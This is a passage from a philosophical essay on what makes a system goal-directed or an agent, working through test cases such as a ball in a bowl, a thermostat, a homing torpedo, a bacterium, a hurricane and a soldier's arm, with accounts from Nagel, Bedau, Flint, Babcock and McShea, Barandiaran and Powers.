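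Nagel feared that if we accept the ball, "goal-directed" would exclude almost nothing, which seems exaggerated. McShea and Babcock exclude a thrown ball, because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind. Alex Flint gives a longer list of exclusions in an essay that came out of work on AI safety. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so even if disturbed on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer.

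A ball in a valley meets this definition, though Flint calls it a weak case because it can recover from only a few kinds of disturbance. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system also recover when someone builds a barrier across the slope. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle keeps its water molecules inside, but it fails the definition because the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. The reference page *Defining optimization* also accepts that simple systems like the ball are optimisers, though boring ones.

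Flint's requirement that the target set be small also excludes the universe as a whole, or makes it an extremely weak case, because nearly all of the universe's possible configurations are already at or close to the maximum disorder it is moving towards. The same reasoning applies to the ball if we count arrangements of molecules. A 10-gram marble that settles 5 centimetres lower gives up about 0.005 joules, which friction spreads as heat among the molecules of the marble, the bowl and the air. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of ways the molecules can be arranged by roughly e raised to the power of 10¹⁸. The marble is therefore at or very near the bottom in almost all of the arrangements, and the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. The ball qualifies only if we describe it by its position and ignore the molecules, whereas Flint describes the universe by its particles.

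Even if we can settle how to describe the ball, accepting that it has a goal raises a more serious problem. A living mammal returns to about 37°C after a cold swim. When it dies, its body cools to room temperature, and if someone warms the body, it cools again. Both behaviors are persistent and plastic. If that is enough for a goal, the living animal has the goal of being at 37°C and its corpse has the goal of being at room temperature. We would then need a term other than "goal" to describe what the animal lost when it died.

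### Requiring a certain structure

Nagel wanted to count the torpedo as goal-directed but not the ball, and he looked for the difference in how a system's parts are related. He required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others at the same moment. Bedau shows that whether a system meets this requirement depends on which variables we choose.

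The most promising choice is the deviation and the correction. For a small marble near the bottom of a round bowl, the restoring force is approximately

*F* = −*mgx*/*R*,

where *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the strength of gravity, *x* the marble's distance from the centre and *R* the radius of the bowl's curve. For a pendulum, we replace *R* with the length of the string. In both cases *x* determines *F*, so the marble can't be 2 centimetres to the left while the bowl pushes it further left. In a room with a thermostat, by contrast, the air can be at 18°C whether the boiler is on or off. The thermostat therefore passes, and the ball and the pendulum fail.

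But if the thermostat is set to 20°C and working, the air cannot stay at 18°C with the boiler off. A controller works by making the correction depend on the deviation, so requiring the two to be independent excludes the systems Nagel wanted to include. After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised his position, Nagel revised it to disregard any dependence the system itself creates. If we disconnect Watt's governor from the steam engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms, because no law of nature connects the two. We could test the thermostat the same way by cutting its wires.

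Bedau replies that we can dismantle the bowl too. If we slice off its sides, the marble no longer returns, so its return also depended on how the system was built. Nagel could answer that a disconnected governor still has arms that can spread by different amounts, whereas a marble on a flat floor has no restoring force that could vary. But suppose we replace the bowl with a bendable sheet. Any slope can occur at any point on the sheet until we bend it into a bowl, and then the marble's position determines the slope beneath it. No law of nature requires that shape. Whether the marble meets Nagel's condition now depends on whether we treat the slope as one of the system's variables or as part of the background. Nagel accepted that his condition was relative in a similar way. He said the engine would no longer count as goal-directed if we included its connection to the governor among the laws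 of nature.

Other choices of variables do worse. Babcock reads Nagel as requiring parts that can act independently, such as two jets on a torpedo. Bedau considers a similar condition, that a system must have at least two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles meet it, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet, since gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back. A thermostat that controls only a boiler does not meet it, because it has only one way to correct the temperature. Also requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would exclude the kidneys and muscles too, because they each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

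The philosopher Robert Van Gulick proposed instead that in a goal-directed system, the causal connection between deviation and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by describing a pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the band's temperature and so its length. This pendulum is very complicated, but it no more has a goal than an ordinary one does.

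The example is less damaging than it looks, because the traffic changes the length of the band regardless of where the bob is. The traffic affects the pendulum but adds no step between the bob's displacement and its return. If the displaced bob tripped a switch that started a motor to push it back, we would have a servomechanism, and it would be much less obvious that it had no goal. The important difference seems to be that a separate part responds to the deviation, and that we could have connected that part to a different correction.

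Flint has a related idea, *retargetability*, which is how easily a tiny change inside a system gives it a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley instead. No change that small would send a ball without a robot to a new destination. A tree is in between, because we would have to alter the genes in all its cells to make it grow leaves of a different shape. Flint does not require an optimising system to be retargetable. Retargetability would also be a poor measure of having a goal, since a thermostat is easier to retarget than a tree.

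Mayr's additional condition was a program, by which he meant coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it to a goal. In his view, the program starts the goal-seeking and negative feedback makes it more precise. Eve-Marie Engels objected that we might as well say that a stone has a program for falling, since we can predict that it will fall when we let go of it. Mayr replied that a falling stone which kills someone in the mountains was not programmed to kill. That is true, but Engels could say that it was programmed only to fall. Mayr's better answer was that all uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. But he also wrote that we infer an organism's program from its behaviour. Unless we can find the program in some other way, we must know which behaviour is goal-directed before we can tell what has a program.

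### Requiring a benefit

Bedau thinks all structural conditions fail because they leave out whether the behavior benefits anyone. The ball's return to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good. To test this, he gives the ball a use without changing how it moves. Suppose a creature keeps its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl. (Many shrimps and jellyfish have a similar organ, a small chamber with a stony grain inside.) Or suppose people place a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases, Bedau says, the marble and bowl acquire a function and become part of a goal-directed system.

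One could object that the larger system makes the difference, not the benefit. Bedau replies that a solar system with many planets and moons could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal. That seems right. But if goals belong to whole systems and functions belong to parts, then the marble has acquired only a function, and the goal of staying upright is the creature's. The example makes a good case that functions depend on value, but a weaker one that goals do, because the creature already had the goal of keeping its balance.

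Bedau's notion of benefit also requires that a thing have interests of its own, which do not depend on what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant, which can flourish or wither. A vortex in a draining bath also needs a continual supply of water, but Bedau denies that the water is good for it. On his view, whether a thing has a goal does not depend on whether an observer cares about the outcome. There are surely undiscovered organisms, and they have goals in which nobody takes an interest. A child who wants the marble to reach the bottom does not give it a goal by wanting this.

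Animals and bacteria often pursue things that do them no good, which is a problem for this view. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can barely use as food. Bedau allows that behaviour can be goal-directed without a benefit if an appropriate person believed or intended that there would be one. This covers a man who takes a useless medicine because he believes it will help, but a bacterium can swim towards a chemical without anyone having beliefs about what is good for it. A defender could say that swimming towards such chemicals usually benefits bacteria. That is plausible, but it makes the bacterium's goal depend on what happens in other cases.

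Bedau proposes that value is necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he admits that this may mean giving up a purely descriptive theory. He does not explain why a plant has interests and a vortex does not, which he says would require a theory of value. Some philosophers look for the answer in how organisms produce and maintain themselves, and thermodynamics offers one possible approach.

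### Running down and working against it

*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) distinguishes two ways of reaching an end. A *terminal* process runs by itself until some variable is as high or as low as outside conditions allow. For example, sugar spreads evenly through tea, and frozen food thaws and warms to the temperature of the kitchen. A *targeted* process uses work from a local source, and the system's internal conditions determine where it stops. Lifting a box onto a shelf and putting on a coat to stay warm are both targeted.

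The ball clearly reaches a resting state rather than a goal, since it stops where it can fall no further. The same distinction separates a living mammal, which uses energy to stay warmer than the room, from a corpse, which cools.

The state in which a process ends does not always show whether the process is targeted or terminal. Deacon and García-Valdecasas count stirring tea as targeted, although the sugar would eventually have spread evenly without it. Presumably the stirrer's target is tea that is sweet before it gets cold. A process can also be terminal even when the system is far from equilibrium. Oil in a pan heated from below can form a regular pattern of hexagonal currents, which lasts as long as heat flows through the oil. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call this terminal because the heat and the properties of the oil entirely determine the pattern, and the currents help to reduce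 the temperature difference that drives them.

They count a process as targeted only if it involves at least two processes that sustain each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary particle called an *autogen*, in which two catalysts help to make each other and a by-product assembles into a shell around them. The shell closes before the raw materials run out. If it breaks open where there are more materials, the reactions start again and rebuild it. The closed particle is inert, so its target is also a kind of resting state. But unlike the marble, the particle reaches that state through its own processes, which can also restore it.

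It is unclear whether the thermostat counts as targeted. It draws on a local source of energy and stops at a value set by its dial, so it fits the first description of a targeted process. But it does not contain processes that sustain each other. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also say that the work in a purposeful process ultimately benefits some recipient, and for a thermostat that recipient must be the resident. The thermostat therefore seems to be targeted only as part of a larger system that includes people.

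García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that McShea's field theory counts too many physical processes as teleological because it overlooks the difference between terminal and targeted change. Living things keep themselves from running down by using matter's tendency to run down, and they generate some of their own guidance. He suggests that field theory could adopt the distinction.

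The disagreement between field theorists and Deacon and García-Valdecasas over whether organisms generate guidance is smaller than their terms suggest. Field theorists can agree that organisms do, since they call a field external only in relation to what it guides. Similarly, Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that each of the autogen's two processes depends on conditions outside itself that the other provides.

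As for counting too many processes, Babcock had already replied to philosophers who ground teleology in self-maintenance. He thinks their accounts may help explain what is special about living things, but doubts they explain as much about goal-directedness. McShea and Babcock add that an embryo's development is directed at becoming something new as well as at keeping itself going. The homing torpedo supports their case even better, because it blows itself up when it reaches its target. If targeted processes have to sustain themselves, the torpedo's goal of reaching the ship must come from the people who built or fired it.

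McShea and Babcock could also accept the distinction within field theory and still count the ball as goal-directed. They could say that gravity guides the ball in a terminal process and that a food gradient guides the bacterium in a targeted one. They would then need more than a single scale of complexity, since we can't tell from the number of levels and parts whether a system is working against its own decay. The addition seems worthwhile because it would let them say what changes when the mammal dies.

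The table shows what each requirement implies for the six test cases.

| What a goal requires | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat and torpedo | Bacterium, beetle and person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some persistence and plasticity | Has a goal, barely | Have goals | Have goals | A cooling corpse has a goal too |
| Independent variables | No goal, if the bowl's shape is background | Have goals | Have goals | The answer depends on what we count as a variable |
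| A program | No goal | Have goals only by analogy | Have goals | We infer the program from the behaviour |
| A benefit | No goal, unless it is of use to someone | Have goals because they serve their users | Have goals, if they usually benefit | We need to know which things have interests |
| A targeted process | No goal | Have goals only together with people | Have goals | A torpedo cannot have a goal of its own |

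Only Nagel's condition excludes the ball and still gives the thermostat a goal without referring to the people who made it or use it.

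## When a goal-directed system is an agent

Most people would hesitate to call a homing torpedo an agent, because its goal comes from the people who built and fired it. An agent has to be the source of its own goal-directed behaviour, but there is disagreement over what that takes. A bacterium that has no food to swim towards is a good example for showing the disagreement.

### Control of the self by the self

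In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea describe two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out to sea, however hard she swims against it. The other swims out to escape the noise of children playing in the shallows. Field theory treats both movements as goal-directed because a larger structure guides each. The rip current is wholly outside the first swimmer, but the second swimmer's movement depends on her own wish for peace and quiet. Babcock and McShea take this wish to be a large pattern of activity in her brain. It directs a smaller motor centre, which directs the nerves and muscles she swims with. Her movement is her own action because the guiding field and the parts it guides all belong to her.

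They therefore define agency as control of the self by the self. A system has agency to the extent that the fields guiding it lie inside it. This fits their claim that guidance always comes from outside the guided thing, because the wish is outside the motor centre it guides but inside the swimmer.

They take their sense of "control" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributes it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *A* controls *B* if and only if changes in *A* are reliably reflected in changes in *B*. Unlike a thermostat's control, this kind requires no measurement or comparison with a set point, so by this definition the wind controls a weathervane.

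The definition is meant to separate control from determinism. In a deterministic world, someone who throws a pair of dice determines how they land through the force and angle of her throw, but she does not control the result, because she cannot reliably throw a double six. Earlier events could likewise determine all her decisions, and she would still be an agent if those decisions controlled what she did. Babcock and McShea (2023) make a similar point about freedom in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, arguing that freedom is always freedom from something in particular, such as debt or tyranny, and that freedom from all constraint makes no sense.

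On this view, agency comes in degrees. A falling rock has almost none because it controls no part of itself. A bacterium has some because it controls the flagella it swims with. A beetle has more because it has many internal levels, which are also why it ranked above the ball in goal-directedness. A person has more still. Babcock and McShea offer this only as a rule of thumb. Internal levels make control possible but do not guarantee it, just as a driver controls both a minivan and a Porsche but controls the Porsche better.

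### The bacterium outside a gradient

Without a food gradient to climb, *E. coli* continues to run and tumble, but in no particular direction. Babcock and McShea conclude that the aimless bacterium has *more* agency, because no outside field now shares control of it. They say the same of a dung beetle when an experimenter covers its eyes. It wanders, but with greater control over its own movement. They compare this to a person living beyond the reach of any government's laws.

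They know many readers will think this goes too far, but they defend it as a virtue of the theory. They say that agency, like many other biological properties, is most useful in moderation. A bacterium that stays out of every gradient is fully agential but starves. Organisms do well by giving up some agency to their surroundings in exchange for what the surroundings offer.

Just as a fur coat can be too thick, perhaps an organism can have too much agency. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that more agency must be better for its owner, but it shows only that an aimless bacterium *could* have more agency and be worse off for it. We still need a reason to think that it does have more.

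Babcock and McShea's reason is that the structures inside the bacterium exercise greater control over its direction. This is doubtful by their own standard, because the cell's chemistry affects how often it tumbles but not which way it faces afterwards. In a gradient, the cell can delay its next tumble while conditions are improving, so it has some control over where it ends up. It seems to have gained this control from the gradient.

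They could reply that the cell controls its flagella in both places, and that outside the gradient nothing else does. Suppose, for illustration, that random changes inside the cell add one unit to the variance of its tumbling rate, and that moving through a gradient adds three. The internal share of the variance is then 100 per cent outside the gradient and 25 per cent inside it, but the internal amount is one unit in both places. So the bacterium in the gradient has less agency only if agency is a share. But Babcock and McShea rank the rock, the bacterium, the beetle and the person by the amount of internal direction. If they ranked them by share, a bacterium adrift in still water might rank above a person waiting at a red light.

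The two swimmers suggest that, in thinking about the gradient, we should ask whether an influence works through a system's own controls or overrides them. A rip current moves a swimmer whatever she wants, but the children's noise moves her only because she hears it and wants quiet. If she had wanted company, the same noise would have drawn her back to the shore. Food affects a bacterium's course as the noise affects the swimmer, through the cell's own receptors, and would not steer a cell without them. Skinner's sense of control does not separate the two kinds of influence, because changes in the current and changes in the noise both reliably change where a swimmer goes.

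The aimless bacterium may still have agency. A person strolling with no destination is still an agent, and she will turn back if it rains. Similarly, the bacterium will start to climb a gradient as soon as it meets one, and wandering is a reasonable way to find one. If agency is a capacity, the bacterium has the same capacity with or without a gradient, but uses more of it when there is one.

But a mutant's flagella might respond to its internal signals as reliably as ever while its receptors no longer affected those signals. The mutant would wander the same way whether or not food was nearby. If agency is internal control, it would have at least as much agency as a normal bacterium outside a gradient, and no gradient could reduce that agency. Yet it could not swim towards food. The mutant is better evidence than the aimless bacterium that control without a target falls short of agency.

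People disagree partly because they have different concepts of an agent in mind. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes a range of concepts that Okasha has distinguished. In the most minimal, an agent is any source of action whose motive force is internal. In the most demanding, an agent's activity expresses a prior mental intention. The concepts in between require some norm. The mutant is an agent in the minimal sense, but it is hard to see what its swimming could succeed or fail at.

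### The hurricane

Babcock and McShea's definition doesn't require an agent to be alive, and they think a hurricane has some agency. Warm, wet air rising from a tropical ocean drives the hurricane as a whole. This guidance comes from outside, so it gives the hurricane no agency, just as gravity gives a rock none. But as the storm rotates, a calm eye forms with a wall around it, and the much larger rotating mass directs both. Because the rotating mass, the eye and the wall are all parts of the hurricane, the hurricane directs itself to that extent.

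If this is right, it is hard to attribute agency to hurricanes but not to torpedoes and heated houses. A torpedo's circuits direct its rudder, so the torpedo has some agency. A heated house contains both the heating equipment and the air whose temperature the equipment directs, so the house also has a little agency, even if the thermostat alone has none. Babcock and McShea could accept this, since they allow very small degrees of agency.

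López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object to broad accounts of this kind. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. They hold that a user or designer assigns a thermostat its purpose, whereas a cell's norms arise from how the cell maintains itself. In their theory, a system is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. A field theorist can correctly reply that where a norm comes from is a separate matter from how much a system controls itself. But people usually ask whether something is an agent because they want to know whose goal it is pursuing, and they cannot learn that from how much internal control it has.

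### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient.

*Individuality* means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a container fails this condition because the container, not the gas, determines where the gas ends. A living cell meets it by continually making its own membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that boundaries cannot always depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent and needs a boundary. If that boundary depended on another observer, the explanation would never end.

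*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of its interaction with its surroundings. Requiring the system to supply the energy seems too strict a test of this. Rosenblueth and his colleagues used that test in 1943 and had to class a soaring bird as passive, but gliding on the wind is surely something a bird does. Another test is to look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. This could miss the difference between a woman who dives off a cliff and one who falls, because they move in almost the same way except for a split second at the edge.

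Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe the asymmetry as *modulation*. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* that of its environment, each affects how the other changes:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

Here *Q* stands for the conditions under which they interact, such as solid rock under the diver's feet. So far the relation is symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from a third equation,

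Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), with *p* in *Q*,

in which *p* is some subset of those conditions and *T* is a limited period. For that period, the system's own state changes the terms of the interaction. The diver tenses her legs and jumps, and the rock no longer holds her up. Gravity does almost all the rest, but it could do so only because of what she did. The woman who slips did not change the conditions of her fall in this way.

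*Normativity* means that the system acts according to a goal or norm of its own, and so can fail. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A patient with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremor, but the tremor serves no norm of hers, so it is not an action. When a mother keeps her kitten warm, the warmth meets one of the kitten's own needs, but the mother provides it, so it is not the kitten's action either. By these conditions, a kitten that cried until its mother came would plausibly be an agent, because it would have changed the interaction to suit its need.

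The full definition combines the three conditions. An agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would each run down in isolation, and the network adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. A thermostat does not meet this definition because its parts do not keep one another going. A person does, but some of her actions, such as posting a letter, do little to keep her alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by letting the network consist of habits or social relations as well as chemical reactions. This works well for a habit that would fade if she stopped practising it, but is less convincing when the letter is the only one she ever writes to someone.

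A bacterium climbing a food gradient is their standard example of an agent, but under the definition a system is an agent only with respect to a particular interaction. Without a gradient, the bacterium's tumbling does not regulate its contact with food, although the cell may still be an agent with respect to the ions it pumps across its membrane. Babcock and McShea think that removing the gradient increases the bacterium's agency, but the 2009 conditions imply that it removes one interaction in which the bacterium can be an agent.

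The two groups also disagree about how the gradient is relevant. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that the cell detects only a succession of stronger and weaker concentrations, not its own position in space. They say it is irrelevant to the bacterium that these concentrations form a spatial gradient. It seems the cell would indeed lengthen its runs if there were no gradient and someone raised the concentration evenly everywhere. But then the longer runs would not take it anywhere better. The gradient explains why the runs together take the cell towards food, although the changes in concentration explain each run.

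### Self-maintenance and response

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's *Biological Autonomy* (2015) gives a related *organisational account*, which bases agency on closure, meaning that an organism's parts depend on each other and together maintain the organism. Moreno and Mossio, like Babcock and McShea, consider a bacterium climbing a gradient a minimal agent. Babcock and McShea identify two differences between the accounts.

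Moreno and Mossio describe a feature of the environment as *triggering* a bacterium's movement, whereas field theorists say that it *guides* the movement. A starting pistol triggers a race but does not steer the runners. Field theory seems closer to the truth here, because the concentration affects the bacterium throughout its movement. If the gradient reversed, the bacterium would tend to turn back.

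The two accounts also differ on the bacterium outside a gradient. Babcock and McShea expect that Moreno and Mossio would not call its behaviour agential, because its swimming machinery is not contributing to its self-maintenance at that moment. But if a bacterium finds food by wandering, the wandering contributes over a longer period. Moreno and Mossio could therefore count it as agency because it serves the bacterium's survival, whereas Babcock and McShea count it as agency because nothing outside is guiding it.

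Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh gave another influential definition in 2022, which *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball, 2023) quotes as typical of biology. They define agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They do not require intentions or desires, and like field theorists they give the environment an important role. But on their definition, a bacterium shows agency in how it responds to a food gradient, so it would be odd to say that the gradient reduces its agency.

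Babcock and McShea object that Sultan and her colleagues have no good reason to limit agency to living things, because a hurricane fits their description. It takes in warm air, uses the energy to form and maintain itself, and responds to its own internal conditions by developing an eye. The objection holds if "respond" is read loosely. But a bacterium changes course when food becomes scarcer, whereas a hurricane that drifts over cold water weakens without changing course to find warmer water. If regulation means changing what one does in a way that tends to preserve oneself, the bacterium regulates itself and the hurricane probably does not.

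### The relocation test

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) treat agency and goal-directedness in biological systems as the same thing. They propose a thought experiment in which something is moved from its place to somewhere else in its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it can do so only in a particular position within a larger system, any goal belongs to the larger system.

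A human gene fails the test because a cell would generally not copy it in a random part of the nucleus, and outside the nucleus it would eventually decay. Most organs and tissues also fail. A surgeon would have to reconnect an organ, and a skin graft dies without a good blood supply. Many cells pass, though a long motor neuron does not. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. A honeybee colony, for example, can survive when a beekeeper moves its hive.

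The results depend on which environment we choose. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Those that code for the necessary enzymes pass the test inside a cell, while others pass only if the cell already contains them. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary, and they compare it to the reference class problem in probability. A man's chance of living to eighty depends on whether we class him with smokers or with mountaineers, and there is no general rule for choosing the class.

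This affects how Bourrat and Barron treat organoids, miniature organ-like structures that biologists grow from stem cells. An organoid can live in a dish, but they say it fails the test if its environment is the whole laboratory, since it would die in most of it. A person placed at random on the Earth's surface would also fail, since she would most likely drown. To let her pass, we have to exclude the sea from her normal environment, but then it is unclear why we can't exclude everything except the dish from the organoid's.

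The test seems to measure how well a thing can live on its own more than whether it pursues anything. A worker honeybee on her own soon dies and normally leaves no offspring, so she does badly on the test, while her colony does well. Yet she flies round obstacles to a flower and back to the hive, which clearly shows persistence and plasticity. The test's advantage is that it concerns a lasting capacity, so a bacterium passes whether or not it is in a gradient now, as long as there is food somewhere in its normal environment.

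The table compares the accounts. A dagger marks an inference from the account's conditions, not a verdict that its proponents state.

| What makes an agent | Thermostat | Torpedo | Bacterium | Hurricane | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | A little agency, if the system is the whole house† | Some agency† | Some agency, and more outside a gradient | Some agency | A great deal of agency |
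| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | Not an agent† | Not an agent† | An agent when it climbs a gradient | Not an agent† | An agent,† but not in a tremor |
| Organisational closure | Not an agent† | Not an agent† | An agent when it climbs a gradient | Not an agent† | An agent† |
| Self-regulation in response to conditions | Not an agent† | Not an agent† | An agent† | Not an agent† | An agent† |
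| Survival after relocation | Not covered | Not covered | A candidate | Not covered | A candidate |

### Does biology need the idea?

Careful people disagree so much about whether a bacterium is an agent that "agent" may not be a useful term for it. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue for this view in *Biological agency*. They criticise the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a capacity for self-determining activity that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find the claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

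In their view, an organism's goals are outcomes that improve its fitness, such as finding a mate, and it seeks them because selection favoured this in the past. For organisms without complex nervous systems, goal-directedness is then simply adaptation. They also argue that a goal can explain behaviour only if we can detect it independently of the behaviour's results. Otherwise we would say that a bacterium swims towards food because food is its goal, and that food is its goal because the bacterium swims towards it. They doubt that anything except natural selection can avoid this circularity. Finally, they suspect that the term brings in psychological assumptions without stating them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports DiFrisco's worry that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

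Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that they have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. Photosynthesis consists of light absorption, electron transfers and so on, but nobody says biologists should drop the word. He thinks agency is also real and has ordinary mechanisms. Selection doesn't make agency redundant either. It explains why foxes get hungry and chase hares, but not how hunger works, which way a particular hare turns or why a tired fox gives up.

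Ball also answers the charge of circularity reasonably, at least for the fox, since one can study the decision-making circuits in its brain whether or not it catches the hare. But his reply gives up the ambitious claim that DiFrisco and Gawne attacked. If agency has ordinary mechanisms and doesn't compete with existing explanations, they can still ask what a general notion of it adds to the study of fox brains and bacterial receptors. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes two requirements for a scientific account of agency, causal location and explanatory indispensability. Ball makes a good case that agency meets the first by having a place among natural causes. He hopes that a theory of agency would also explain how organisms prioritize competing goals, but this hope doesn't show that the notion is indispensable.

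One of Ball's examples helps the sceptics. He describes a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its host much as a fox pursues a hare, but phages cannot propel themselves and generally reach a bacterium by drifting into it. Ball himself wrote in an earlier review that viruses lack the autonomy of true agents. That review has a better example, a late-1950s film of a white blood cell crawling after a zigzagging bacterium, presumably by following a chemical trail, and eating it.

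Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They think that talking about goals is useful shorthand and a source of hypotheses, even for hearts and genes, which fail their test. But it can also mislead. Biologists once believed that worker bees exist to serve the queen, and this belief hid how much the workers collectively control her. This seems a sensible policy for choosing explanations, and it doesn't require deciding what an agent is.

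### Is agency relative to an observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, who work on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward), explain the disagreement differently. They argue that a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices about how to apply the conditions of agency. They adapt their conditions from the 2009 conditions and say that each requires a choice.

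- *Boundary:* Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *Source of action:* whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model, and two reasonable models can give different answers.
- *Goal:* any behaviour fits some goal. One could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
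- *Adaptation:* a thermostat that follows a fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

A result from their own field supports the point about goals. Suppose we try to infer a system's goal by finding a reward that its behaviour maximises. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour we observe, because all behaviour then earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

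Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact definition of a frame and no formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention Dennett's idea that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful.

The example of adaptation does not show that agency is relative, because changing one's output and changing one's rule are different properties. Once we say which property we mean, a system either has it or does not, whatever frame we choose. *E. coli* has both, because it changes its tumbling in response to food and then changes the sensitivity of its receptors.

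The argument about goals is also weaker when we can intervene. If we paint the rock to look like a loaf of bread, it does nothing to restore its appearance, so it is neither persistent nor plastic with respect to the supposed goal of looking like a rock. Experiments cannot remove every ambiguity, as Scheffler's thermostat example showed, but they rule out many silly goals.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes an information-processing test that any agent must pass. The system must transform its input irreversibly, and the way it does so must be able to change over time. A simple thermostat meets only the first requirement. Its transformation is irreversible because we cannot tell from a running boiler whether the room is at 12°C or 18°C, but the setting changes only when the resident changes it. A bacterium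 that adjusts its own receptors plausibly meets both requirements. The test still requires us to decide what counts as part of the system, because a heating system that includes the resident can also change its setting.

Barandiaran and colleagues give a reason to prefer some boundaries. Taking away Bohr's stick leaves the person's vital processes running, but taking away a cell's membrane soon stops the reactions inside. This makes the membrane part of the cell in a way that the stick is not part of the person. But dependence can be a matter of time, since a person can survive for weeks without food but only minutes without air. An ant can walk alone for a while, but Babcock and McShea suggest that for many behaviours the colony is the agent and the ant is mainly a part of it.

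Abel and colleagues are right that "is it an agent?" is an incomplete question. We have to say which system we mean, in which interaction and over what period. But they also call these choices arbitrary, which does not follow. A train's speed is relative to the ground or to another train, but once we say which, the answer is not up to us and does not depend on anyone measuring it. Similarly, we can test whether a certain bacterium can regulate its contact with food over the next ten minutes by putting it in a food gradient and watching how it moves.

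## Targets set by a higher level of control

A resident sets a thermostat's target by turning the dial, usually for a reason such as cold hands. Changing the set point helps her keep something else steady. The simplest answer to where an organism's targets come from is that, likewise, a higher-level control loop inside the organism sets the target of a lower-level one.

### Loops that adjust other loops

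The psychologist William Powers gave this answer its best-known form in a 1973 article, which he reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (1989). He imagines a soldier standing at attention who may be controlling the angle of his arm. A sideways force of one kilogram would raise a limp arm by about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves only one degree, so his muscles must be opposing the push. Powers's general test is that a system is probably controlling a quantity if a disturbance changes that quantity much less than physics predicts for a system that does nothing.

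Now an officer orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it rises and swings sideways as the helicopter approaches. If his nervous system were holding the arm at one angle, it would resist this movement too. Powers explains the change by a second loop, which controls the gap between the direction of the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter. This loop's output is the set point of the loop that controls the arm, so it doesn't drive the muscles directly. We could check this by radioing the pilot to change course and seeing whether the gap stays near zero.

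The arm loop in turn sets the targets of loops that control the force of each muscle, some of them in the spinal cord.

| What the loop controls | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|
| Whether the soldier is obeying the order | Some further reason for obeying |
| The gap between his arm and the helicopter | The loop for obeying |
| The angle of his arm | The loop for pointing |
| The force of each muscle | The loop for the arm's angle |

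Powers says we go up a level by asking why the soldier is doing something, and down by asking how. He treats the top row as a guess that would need its own test. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* gives a more everyday chain, in which survival requires water, which requires drinking from a glass, which requires lifting the glass with a steady hand.

A simple version of the two middle loops has two equations. Let *a* be the angle of the arm, *r* its set point and *h* the direction of the helicopter:

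d*a*/d*t* = *k*(*r* − *a*)

d*r*/d*t* = *c*(*h* − *a*)

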